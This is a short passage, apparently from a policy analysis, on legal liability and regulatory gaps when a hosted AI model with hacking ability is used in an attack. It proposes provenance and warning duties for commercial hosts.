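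The German operator might share liability if a court decided that its machine was a necessary part of the service. The operator in Brazil could also be liable in principle, but the patient would have to identify it and enforce a judgment in Brazil. On sealed hardware, neither operator could have read the request that led to the attack.

If the company moved to a country with no AI law, EU rules would still apply to what it sold in the EU. But regulators would find it harder to collect a fine, and would have to rely on the cloud, card and routing companies that still did business with it.

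None of these laws required the Portuguese company to ask where the model came from, find out whether anyone had tested it, or stop serving it after a credible warning about its hacking ability. A duty to do those things would cost a small host far less than a full evaluation. Limiting the duty to businesses that sell access to highly capable models would exempt private users and unpaid modifiers.
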